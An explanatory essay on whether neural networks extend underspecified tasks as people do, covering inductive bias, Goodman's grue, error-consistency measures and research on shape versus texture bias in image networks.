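# Whether neural networks generalize like humans on underspecified tasks

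## What makes a task underspecified, and what settles how a learner extends it?

A task is underspecified when its examples and instructions fit more than one rule and those rules disagree on new cases. Psychologists have long used such tasks to find out what people assume when they learn. Machine learning researchers now give similar tasks to neural networks, the kind of learning program behind today's AI systems. For example, someone shows you a few green circles and tells you that each is a "dax", then a few purple diamonds and tells you that each is a "fep". Is a green diamond a dax or a fep?

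Anyone who sorted by colour will answer dax, and anyone who sorted by shape will answer fep. Both rules fit every label so far, so neither person has made a mistake. A third, slightly more complicated rule, that a dax must be both green and round, also fits every label.

| Object | Label in the examples | Colour rule | Shape rule | "Green and round" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green circle | dax | dax | dax | dax |
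| Purple diamond | fep | fep | fep | fep |
| Green diamond | none | dax | fep | fep |
| Purple circle | none | fep | dax | fep |

The puzzle is adapted from *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022), where the shapes are swapped, so daxes are green diamonds, feps are purple circles, and the test is a green circle. The paper uses nonsense names so that the categories would be new to both people and programs.

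The green diamond is a cue conflict, a test item on which two cues that agreed in training point to different answers. To answer at all, a learner must favor one cue over the other. Whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit its data equally well is called its inductive bias. Dasgupta and colleagues hold that all learning depends on such biases, since data always leave open how to treat unseen cases. In their own puzzle, they expect people to go by shape and call the green diamond a fep, based on older research into how people extend names.

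### Why more of the same examples do not help

It is tempting to think that a few hundred more green circles and purple diamonds would settle the matter. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows why they would not. For two rules it comes to one line:

P(shape | examples) / P(colour | examples) = [P(examples | shape) / P(examples | colour)] × [P(shape) / P(colour)]

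The left side gives the posterior odds, which compare the two rules' probabilities after the learner has seen the examples. The last fraction gives the prior odds. In a Bayesian description, a rule's prior is its probability before the learner sees any examples. The middle fraction compares how well the two rules predict the examples. When they predict them equally well, it equals one, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

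Suppose a learner starts with three rules and gives a prior probability of 0.6 to "shape decides", 0.2 to "colour decides" and 0.2 to "everything is a dax". The first purple diamond labelled fep eliminates the third rule. The other two rise in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25, so the odds of shape over colour stay at three to one. A thousand more examples of the same two kinds would not change those odds. The learner therefore gives fep a probability of 0.75 for the green diamond, and its preference for fep over dax comes entirely from the prior.

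A purple circle labelled fep, however, would contradict the shape rule and eliminate it. Even a learner who assumes that one label in twenty is wrong would come to favour the colour rule, because the label has a probability of 0.05 under the shape rule and 0.95 under the colour rule. Odds of three to one for shape would become nineteen to three for colour.

Labelling the purple circle still leaves the task underspecified. The rule "green and round" also fits the examples, but it disagrees with the colour rule about the green diamond. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that people typically go by colour at this point. They pass over the more complicated rule even though they have no evidence against it. Labelling the green diamond too would settle that case but leave others open, such as a green triangle.

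"Prior" and "inductive bias" are close in meaning, but it helps to distinguish them. A prior is an explicit list of rules with a probability for each. Experimenters can't inspect such a list in most learners, including people and neural networks, so they have to infer a learner's inductive bias from how it treats green diamonds. Some writers use the two terms interchangeably. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman, 2018) does so, and the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes inductive biases, from the Bayesian point of view, as assumptions about the desired function made before any observations.

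### Grue, and the sense of similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the same problem arises well beyond coloured shapes. He called an object "grue" if it is observed before some future date *t* and is green, or is not observed before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but for an emerald first observed after *t*, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue.

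Nobody expects blue emeralds, but it is hard to say what is wrong with expecting them. The obvious objection is that "grue" is artificial because its definition contains a date. Goodman replied that which words need a date in their definitions depends on the words one starts with. Suppose "bleen" describes things that are blue if observed before *t* and green otherwise. To a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" looks artificial, since it means grue for things observed before *t* and bleen for the rest. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is again one, so the preference for green comes entirely from the prior, and Bayes' rule does not specify where the prior should come from.

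In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine argued that people are born with a sense of similarity that guides how they extend a word to new cases. Two green emeralds strike them as alike, but a green one and a blue one do not, so they extend "green" rather than "grue" to new emeralds. Without some such sense, no one could form a habit, because every new thing would resemble every old thing to the same degree. Quine gave the example of a creature that is rewarded for responding to a red circle and then responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle.

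Quine also suggested why this sense serves people so well. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he counts comparative similarity among "man's animal endowments" and presumes that natural selection produced it, in so far as it fits the regularities of nature. Animals that grouped things badly would have made bad predictions about food and danger. As people grow up, their standards of similarity change and multiply, and science eventually supplies standards very different from the ones they were born with.

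Shared inheritance explains why two strangers who have never discussed emeralds will make the same prediction about the next one, and why a teacher can convey a word with three examples that fit any number of meanings. It explains less well why people are right to expect green. All the selection so far took place before *t*, so a creature that expected grue emeralds would have done just as well up to now as one that expected green ones. Quine's account describes the human prior and its history but doesn't prove that the prior will keep working.

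Quine's illustration does not settle whether the green diamond is a dax or a fep, because a pink ellipse resembles a red circle in both colour and shape. Elsewhere in the essay, Quine describes the innate human sense of quality as slanted towards colour, which would favour dax, while the research on names that Dasgupta and colleagues rely on favours fep. Perhaps people have several senses of similarity and use different ones for different tasks. Quine allowed for something like this in adults.

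In a comment under the passage, the *Evolution Quotes* blogger thinks Quine is roughly right but suspects that people inherit dispositions to form standards of similarity, not the standards themselves. If experience does much to shape those standards, a machine with the right experience might develop something like them without human ancestry.

### Where a neural network gets its bias

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes numbers that encode a picture or a text and outputs a label or a next word. During training, an algorithm called the optimizer compares the output with the right answer for many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

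Large networks are usually trained more than once. Pretraining is the first training, on a very large general dataset such as much of the text on the internet, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. A language model is a network trained in this way to continue text, and a vision-language model takes both images and text as input. These models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. So there are at least two ways to give a vision-language model the dax puzzle. One can fine-tune it on labelled pictures, or show it a few labelled pictures in the prompt and ask about the next. The two methods may not give the same answer.

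A neural network has the capacity to learn "grue", so something else must stop it from doing so. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a well-known family of theorems showing that neural networks can approximate practically any function, and concludes that fitting the training data cannot by itself explain success on new data. A network therefore needs a bias to generalize, just as a person does.

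The bias theorists discuss most is simplicity bias, a preference for simpler rules among those that fit the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes a "soft" version, in which the learner keeps a wide and flexible range of possible rules, excludes none, and prefers the simpler ones that fit the data. Wilson argues that one can build this preference into many kinds of learning program, so neural networks are less unusual than their reputation suggests.

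One proposal is that networks lean toward simple functions because far more settings of the weights compute a simple function than a complex one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites a proof that in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of the space of weights. Training that wanders through this space is then more likely to end up at a simple function, as a dart thrown at a map is more likely to hit a large country.

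Simplicity probably does rule out "grue" for most practical purposes, and it counts against "green and round", which is more complex than "green" or "round" alone. It helps less in choosing between colour and shape, because both rules mention one feature and which is simpler depends on the vocabulary, as it did for Goodman. A program that receives a picture as a grid of coloured dots can read colour from a single dot, but it has to relate many dots to find shape. Dasgupta and colleagues also tested a version of the puzzle that replaced the pictures with points on a plane, using two interchangeable coordinates as the features. A small network then had no basis for favouring either feature, and it performed at chance on the cue conflict.

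A network's bias comes from several sources acting together. One is the architecture, the fixed plan by which the network combines its inputs. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), a study of image generators, describes the architecture as determining which functions are available and the optimizer as selecting one of them. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) adds the starting values of the weights, the measure of error, when training stops and any penalty on complicated solutions. Human designers choose most of these and keep what worked, so the same paper describes a network's bias as inherited from human experience and repeated research. But designers select for good scores on their tests, which need not make a network's judgment resemble a human's.

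Earlier data also affects how a learner extends a task. In Bayesian terms, what a learner concludes from one dataset becomes its prior for the next, and a pretrained network has already learned a great deal before it sees the new task. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) takes language models' need for trillions of words as evidence that they lack the biases that let people learn language from far fewer. But it argues that pretrained networks can have an entirely different set of biases from networks trained from scratch. A finding about one kind of network may therefore be weak evidence about the other.

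*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows mathematically that what a network carries over from pretraining depends on the scale of its starting weights. At some settings, the network benefits when the new task shares features with the old one. If the scale is large enough, that benefit disappears, and so does any benefit from a preference for solutions with few features. Two networks with the same pretraining and fine-tuning data could therefore end up with different biases.

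Nobody can yet predict from a network's design how it will extend an underspecified task. As of November 2026, choosing an architecture or training method to suit a dataset is still largely trial and error, according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026). The only way to find out how a given network will respond to a green diamond is to test it.

In the puzzle set by Dasgupta and colleagues, colour is the true rule and shape is a distraction, yet they expect people to answer by shape. A network that copied people faithfully would then give the answer that the experimenters count as wrong. The intended extension of a task, meaning how the person who set it would want it carried over to new cases, can therefore differ from the extension most people would choose from the examples. Both can differ from what people predict a network will do, and someone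 who relies on the network is relying on that prediction.

This leaves open whether neural networks generalize as people do when the examples allow more than one option, and whether that matters for getting AI systems to do what people mean.

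## What would count as generalizing like a human?

A network's answer to the green diamond can count as human-like by at least three standards. It can be the answer most people would give, match the intended extension, or be the answer people expect from the network. These standards often agree, so it is easy to mistake evidence that a network meets one for evidence that it meets another.

### Where the standards come apart

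In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, the students wrote down more sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Only six students got it right with their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule, most often "increasing intervals of two". A network that copied the most common wrong answer would reject 5, 9, 40, which fits Wason's rule.

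Wason chose an example that also fit many narrower and more obvious rules. Someone who wanted to teach "increasing order" would have picked a less regular example, so the students' most common answers probably differed more from the intended one than they would in ordinary teaching.

People's own choices can also differ from what they predict a network will choose. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used handwritten digits that other researchers had altered so that a network misread them, such as a 4 that it classified as a 7. People still see a 4. But when Zhou and Firestone asked 200 people how the network had classified the digits, 89% of them did better than chance. A network that answers 7 therefore does roughly what people predict, but not what they would choose or what the writer meant. The task was easier because participants knew that the network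 had made a mistake and only had to guess which one.

The intended and predicted choices differ when a network is unexpectedly right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that can do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. Anyone who had watched it fail the easier questions would expect it to fail the harder ones too.

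People can also predict a system without understanding it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026), participants predicted what various algorithms would do, and those who better understood an algorithm's objective were more accurate. But 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right even though their understanding of the objective had little or nothing in common with the real one. Their predictions may fail on different cases.

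The standard that matters depends on what the network is for. A psychologist who wants a model of human learning needs the network to make the choices people most often make, including mistaken ones. Someone who gives a network instructions wants it to extend them to new cases as intended. Someone deciding whether to leave a network unsupervised needs to be able to predict what it will do, and a predictable error may do less harm than an unpredictable one.

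### From accuracy to individual errors

Whichever standard one picks, one also has to choose how closely to compare networks with humans. The crudest measure is accuracy, the share of items a learner gets right. It reveals little about underspecified tasks, because a learner that sorts by colour and a learner that sorts by shape will both score 100% on green circles and purple diamonds.

An experimenter can learn more from ambiguous items, by showing learners many pictures in which shape conflicts with another cue and counting how often each learner goes by shape. But two learners with the same count may still choose differently on many of the pictures. If each independently goes by shape on 70% of the pictures, they will agree on only about 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

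To find such differences, one has to compare answers item by item. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which captures whether two observers fail on the same items. They compute it as Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then:

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

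kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

"Agreement" here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. If two observers each classify 80% of pictures correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A kappa of one means that they always succeed and fail together, and zero means that they agree no more often than expected by chance.

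*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive interpretation of kappa. When two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of responses one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce their level of agreement. In the example, that share is 37.5%.

Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. The networks agreed with one another more than people did, even when their designs differed considerably, perhaps partly because they had all learned from the same labelled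 photographs.

Kappa can't be high when two observers differ a lot in accuracy. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, so a typical person and network could agree on at most 79% of items, which caps kappa at about 0.56. Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 benchmark of 52 networks and confirmed that people agree with each other more than networks agree with people, but many of the differences between networks were too small to distinguish from chance. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer.

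Error consistency is also hard to apply to underspecified tasks because it requires a right answer, and the green diamond has no right answer until someone chooses one. The measure also counts two observers as agreeing if one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a chair. Researchers can avoid both problems by computing kappa on the answers themselves (dax or fep), not on whether they are right.

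Even perfect agreement would not prove that two learners work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that use different methods and always return the same list.

Learners can also be compared by their internal similarity structure, meaning which things they represent as alike, regardless of the answers they give. Quine's innate sense of similarity belongs at this level. Researchers can read a network's internal activity directly and compare it with brain recordings or with people's judgments of similarity. Here too, a match at one level does not guarantee a match at another. CORnet-S, a brain-inspired network, led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well their activity predicts the firing of neurons in primates looking at the same pictures. Yet its kappa with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's and slightly worse than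 the 0.080 of AlexNet, a network from 2012.

### Fair and unfair comparisons

A person and a network may answer differently because of how they were tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. Babies, for example, seem to know that things fall, since they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their toys, apparently only because they lack the motor control to act on this knowledge.

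Firestone argues that machines deserve the same allowance, and calls comparisons that make it "species-fair". Experimenters can give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. Several common practices fall short of this:

- **Answer format.** Many image networks can only choose from a fixed list of labels. Faced with a meaningless pattern of grey bars, such a network may answer "crossword puzzle", while a person is free to say "grey bars".
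- **Viewing time.** A person who studies a picture for a minute can reason about it, while many image networks process it in a single pass, which is closer to a human glance.
- **Instructions.** Of Michelangelo's *David*, one person might say "man" and another "marble" without seeing it any differently. A network may likewise report a feature that the experimenter did not have in mind.
- **Prior experience.** A network that goes by texture may have learned from photographs in which texture was enough. Some networks switched to shape after training on pictures that made texture useless.

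Giving people the same short list of labels as the machine removes an unfair difference, but it can also make the two seem more alike than they are. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the machine's labels, 98% of them agreed with it more often than chance on pictures like the grey bars. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reply that this agreement was weak, and that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. They found that agreement fell almost to chance once they controlled for details such as the choice of pictures and labels.

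A recent experiment shows how hard it is to test children and neural networks under equal conditions. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught new categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network, using the same pairs of pictures. With one labelled pair out of six, and pairs that made the relevant feature easy to spot, the children scored 100% on categories defined by shape and 69% on those defined by size. The network scored 53% on shape and 91% on size. For the unlabelled pairs, however, the children heard only "Look at these!", while the network received a signal about whether the two pictures belonged to the same category. The network also went through its training 200 times, so the scores may not reflect a difference in bias alone.

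In *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?*, Bier, Kantor and colleagues (2019) suggest avoiding some of these problems by asking which of two rules each learner finds harder, instead of comparing scores directly. If people learn rule A faster than rule B and a network learns B faster than A, the reversal is informative even if the network needs a million examples and people need ten. By this test, the reversal between shape and size in Qiu and Leong's experiment is still informative.

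How much fairness matters also depends on the standard. Firestone asks whether networks process images as people do, and for that question it makes sense to look past superficial obstacles to performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction between ability and performance to language models. But someone who uses a network for a task gets only its performance under the conditions at hand. An ability to follow the intended extension is of little use to them unless they can bring it out.

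### Which humans?

People do not all generalize alike. Bier and colleagues gave people Bongard problems, puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that separates the shapes on the left from those on the right. More than 95% found the rule when it was triangles against circles, and 76% when it was threes against fours. Only 36% found it when the shapes on the left all narrowed in the middle, so a network that failed that problem would be behaving like most people.

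How people generalize also depends on their age. Firestone says a small child would almost certainly do badly on Brain-Score's behavioural tests, despite having a human brain. Bier and colleagues suspect that people solve the easier Bongard problems with concepts they picked up along with words like "three" and "circle", which very young children haven't learned yet. Generalization also varies with language and culture. In a 1997 study of how people extend a new name for a simple solid object, the psychologists Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner found that English speakers mostly went by shape, while Japanese speakers were divided between shape and material.

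People are also easy to overrate. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. Bier and colleagues note that people who can define an even number correctly still sometimes call 798 odd.

Researchers usually handle this variation by measuring how well people agree with each other and treating that as the ceiling for networks. Brain-Score, for example, divides a network's kappa with people by the kappa between people. For ResNet-50 on the shape-and-texture pictures, that would be 0.068 / 0.331, or about a fifth of the ceiling. This is somewhat harsh on networks, because people tend to be closer in accuracy to each other than to a network, and Klein and colleagues point out that this alone raises the kappa between people.

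A network can also exceed the ceiling set by how often people agree with each other. Suppose 75% of people call the green diamond a fep and 25% call it a dax. Two people picked at random will agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but a network that always answers fep will agree with a random person 75% of the time, even though it doesn't reproduce the spread of human answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) lists a similar fault among the known problems with using language models in place of human participants, which is that they underestimate how much people's answers vary. That is a serious failing if the aim is to imitate a population, but if the aim is to follow one person's intention, imitating the spread would be worse than always giving the popular answer, since the network would give the minority answer a quarter of the time.

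### Rules, examples and statistical patterns

Two learners can also give the same answer for different reasons, then give different answers on the next case. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) offer terms for describing such differences in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*. They point out that "generalization" can refer to a process, its product, or the use of that product on new cases. The process may be abstraction, extension or analogy. In the dax puzzle, inferring "daxes are green" from a few green circles is abstraction, and applying that rule to a green triangle is extension. Adapting the idea to sort sounds by pitch would be analogy.

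The product of generalization can be a rule, a typical example, a set of remembered examples or a probability distribution. This part of the classification is the most useful here because different products can give the same answers on every case tested so far. A learner who has stored the rule "green" and one who has stored the green circles will both call the next green circle a dax, but they may disagree about a green diamond.

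Ilievski and colleagues sort machine methods into statistical ones, which include neural networks; knowledge-informed ones, which start from an explicit theory; and instance-based ones, which compare each new case with stored cases. They hold that people tend toward sparse, reusable concepts, while statistical systems learn patterns that fail too far from the training data. This contrast is too simple for comparing people with today's networks. In their summary table, they mark statistical methods as unable to learn from a few samples, but elsewhere they call language models' ability to do so remarkable. They also cite evidence that people sometimes categorize by remembered examples.

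Their classification is more helpful on how deep the resemblance needs to be. They argue that people and AI systems can generally work together if their outputs match. But if a system predicts one type of tumour and a doctor diagnoses another, the two have to compare how they reached their conclusions, which requires some shared concepts. None of this predicts whether a given network will generalize by colour or by shape, since a learner could abstract either rule from the same examples.

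## Do networks extend a new name by shape, as people do?

Research on how children learn names suggests that people will call the green diamond a fep. In 1988, the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed children an unfamiliar object and told them, "This is a dax." Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the object as a blue wooden U, about two inches square. The experimenters then brought out seven other objects. Some had the same shape but a different size, some were cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some matched the dax in size and texture but not in shape.

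The experimenter sometimes held up one object and asked, "Is this a dax?", and sometimes held up two and asked which of them was a dax. Answers to the first question show where a child thinks the name stops applying. When choosing between two objects, a child shows only which is the better candidate, since the child might have rejected both if asked about each alone. Most tests of neural networks use the second kind of question.

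According to a Macmillan textbook caption, the children mostly extended the name to the object with the same shape, even when its size or texture differed. Psychologists call this preference for shape over colour, texture or size the shape bias. According to a research summary on Grantome, a grant database, the participants were two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults.

Whether people extend a new name by shape depends on the test. In *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, two-year-olds went by shape when they learned a word for a solid object, but took a word for something like mud or sand to mean the kind of substance. In other experiments, the preference for shape disappeared when the objects were more complex, when children saw them in context, or when children no longer had to choose.

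*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) traces this research to a puzzle of Quine's. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean rabbit, animal, white thing or "undetached parts of rabbits". Children face the same problem with every new word and usually solve it quickly, so psychologists proposed several biases that would narrow the options. These include the shape bias and mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each thing has only one name. A child who knows the word "cup" and hears "dax" will look for something other than the cup.

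### From a shape bias to a texture bias

Ritter and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the shape bias in a convolutional network called Inception. Inception was trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and could only output labels from that collection. The researchers therefore ignored its labels and used the list of numbers it computes just before choosing one. The network treats pictures with similar lists as alike.

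Each trial used pictures of three objects, the second matching the first in shape but not colour and the third matching it in colour but not shape. The network converted each picture to numbers, and its choice was whichever of the last two had numbers closer to those of the first. It chose the shape match 68% of the time on photographs of objects from earlier experiments with children, and 97% of the time on a second set of pictures collected from the internet. One trial in the second set offered a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo as matches for a silver tuning fork. The shape match there is also the same kind of object, so the higher figure may not be due to shape alone.

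The researchers also trained 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their preference for shape varied, averaging 63% with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The preference also fluctuated widely within a single copy during training. On average it grew early in training, which Ritter and colleagues compare to the 1988 finding that the preference was stronger in older children than in younger ones, and strongest in adults.

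However, colour may have been a weak alternative to shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested shape against texture instead (CNNs are convolutional networks). They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

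The researchers summarized the answers with what is now the standard shape-bias score:

shape-bias score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. Four networks trained on ImageNet scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. A typical network classified the cat with elephant skin as an elephant. This became one of the best-known differences between human and machine vision, and writers on AI risk later discussed it.

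The shape-bias score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that their own ResNet-50 matched the shape on 11.7% of pictures and the texture on 48.4%. Its score was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. It gave some other answer on the remaining 40% of pictures, so texture accounted for about four-fifths of the answers that the score counts but only about half of all its answers.

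The test also differs from the dax test in a more basic way, because it uses cats and elephants, which both people and networks already know. It therefore measures how they recognize familiar things when the cues disagree, rather than how they extend a new name.

### What the training pictures contribute

ImageNet is an underspecified task because shape and texture each usually indicate the right label. Geirhos and colleagues illustrated this with networks that can use only nine-by-nine-pixel patches of a picture, and so cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. Such a network still had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70% of the time. A network that relies on texture has therefore learned a rule that fits most of its examples.

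To change this, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch-based network's score on the same measure fell to 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures reached a shape-bias score of 81%, which shows that its design allows it to use shape but that training on the original photographs had done little to encourage this.

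Hermann and colleagues trained networks directly on pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. They trained some networks to classify by shape and others by texture, and the networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. On pictures of large letters built out of small copies of another letter, the older network AlexNet learned to identify the large letter from fewer examples than the small one.

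They then examined random cropping, a routine step in training that shows the network a different portion of each photograph every time. A crop may cover as little as 8% of the picture. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur and no outline, which makes fur the more dependable clue. When the researchers always cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's score rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, so random cropping explains only part of the texture bias. They raised the score to 62.2% by combining colour distortion, blurring, added noise, larger crops and longer training.

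Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) took the idea further in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* by imitating how eyesight develops. Newborns have blurry vision, see colours faintly and miss fine differences in contrast. The researchers combined decades of measurements of how these abilities improve up to the age of 25, then degraded the training pictures to match. In one version, each pass through the pictures stood for two months of life. They tested the trained networks on sharp pictures.

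The version that most favoured shape scored 90%, in the same range as children aged four to six, who average 88%. Networks that experienced only the development of contrast sensitivity scored 73%, while those that experienced only the development of sharpness scored 41%, so blur was not the main reason for the shape bias. Scrambling the order of the stages weakened the bias.

The table compares ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, all tested on cue-conflict pictures. Accuracy can be compared only between networks from the same source, because Lu and colleagues used a different collection of photographs for the networks listed here.

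| Training | Source | Shape-bias score | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | Hermann and colleagues | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Centre crops | Hermann and colleagues | 28.4% | 70.7% |
| Larger crops, altered colours, blur, noise, longer training | Hermann and colleagues | 62.2% | 71.1% |
| Repainted photographs | Geirhos and colleagues | 81% | 60.2% |
| Standard training | Lu and colleagues | 34% | 63.0% |
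| Visual diet, tuned for accuracy | Lu and colleagues | 70% | 65.0% |
| Visual diet, balanced | Lu and colleagues | 83% | 58.7% |

A stronger preference for shape usually lowers accuracy somewhat, which makes sense if texture is a useful clue in ordinary photographs. But accuracy doesn't have to fall. The visual diet tuned for accuracy improved both measures, and Geirhos and colleagues did slightly better than standard training by using a mix of repainted and ordinary photographs, then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones.

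Size may also help. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported a score of 87% for a vision transformer, a newer design that lets every part of a picture influence every other part. It had more than 800 times as many weights as ResNet-50 and learned from far more pictures. So neural networks don't always score low, and there are at least two very different ways to raise their scores.

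A high score still doesn't guarantee that a network sees shape as people do. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on pictures of natural scenes whose parts together form a hidden shape that people recognize easily. The standard ResNet-50 found the shape in 8.7% of them, and one trained on repainted photographs found it in only 14.3%. ChatGPT-4o scored 15.2%, and the researchers' own most shape-biased network did best, at 36.2%. Training on repainted photographs had taught the ResNet-50 to prefer shape to texture in one kind of picture, but it helped little with hidden shapes.

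### What the test contributes

The other criticism is that in the cue-conflict pictures, the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat, so the picture has more texture than any real object would. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, made the test more like the one used with children, in the spirit of Firestone's species-fair comparisons. They showed networks an object, a shape match and a texture match, and compared the networks' internal numbers as Ritter and colleagues had done, so they didn't have to discard any answers.

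With the original backgrounds, ResNet-50 chose shape only 2% of the time. As the researchers faded the background to white, every network chose shape more often. ResNet-50 ended up choosing it just over half the time. Three others reached 70–80%: a vision transformer, a network trained on video from a young child's head-mounted camera, and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures.

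However, an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also chose shape. This may have been because an object and its shape match filled exactly the same part of the picture, which would make them similar even in a crude comparison of pixels. The researchers therefore moved the objects to random positions, but the networks still chose shape more often than texture.

The final experiment was the closest to the dax test, using 16 simple shapes and 16 textures in new combinations. Here the preference for shape was weaker, and some networks chose by texture when the objects were large. When the objects were in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 fell to chance, while the trained one stayed above it. Training on photographs had therefore given it some preference for shape that carried over to new objects. But the networks differed from one another much more than people do.

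The design of the test may also explain part of the human result. In the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category. Someone who noticed both a cat and an elephant could have chosen the cat because its icon looked more like the picture. Tartaglini and colleagues raise this possibility, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of three flaws in the test. The other two are that the background is textured and that the supposed textures often contain pieces of shape, such as the outlines of clock faces, so an answer counted as "texture" may be based on small shapes.

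Burgert and colleagues instead measured reliance by removing one cue at a time and seeing how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller parts such as ears or wheels. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures.

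A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after the texture was smoothed, but only 28% after the six-by-six shuffle. If it had recognized objects mainly by texture, it should have done much better on the shuffled images, whose pieces keep their texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied on local shape. People kept 98% of their accuracy after smoothing and 76% after the shuffle. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 87% and 62%, and a version of CLIP kept 95% and 76%, very close to people.

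The smoothing was weaker than the finer shuffle. In the researchers' measurements, a smoothing filter with nearly identical settings left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The small effect of smoothing may therefore understate how much networks use texture. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. The claim that standard networks rely heavily on local shape looks sound, but the claim that they use little texture is less secure.

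More importantly for underspecified tasks, a network can rely on one feature yet prefer another when the two conflict. It may need shape to recognize most ordinary photographs and still answer "elephant" when shown a cat with elephant skin. Burgert and colleagues' results undermine the usual explanation for that answer, but networks still give it.

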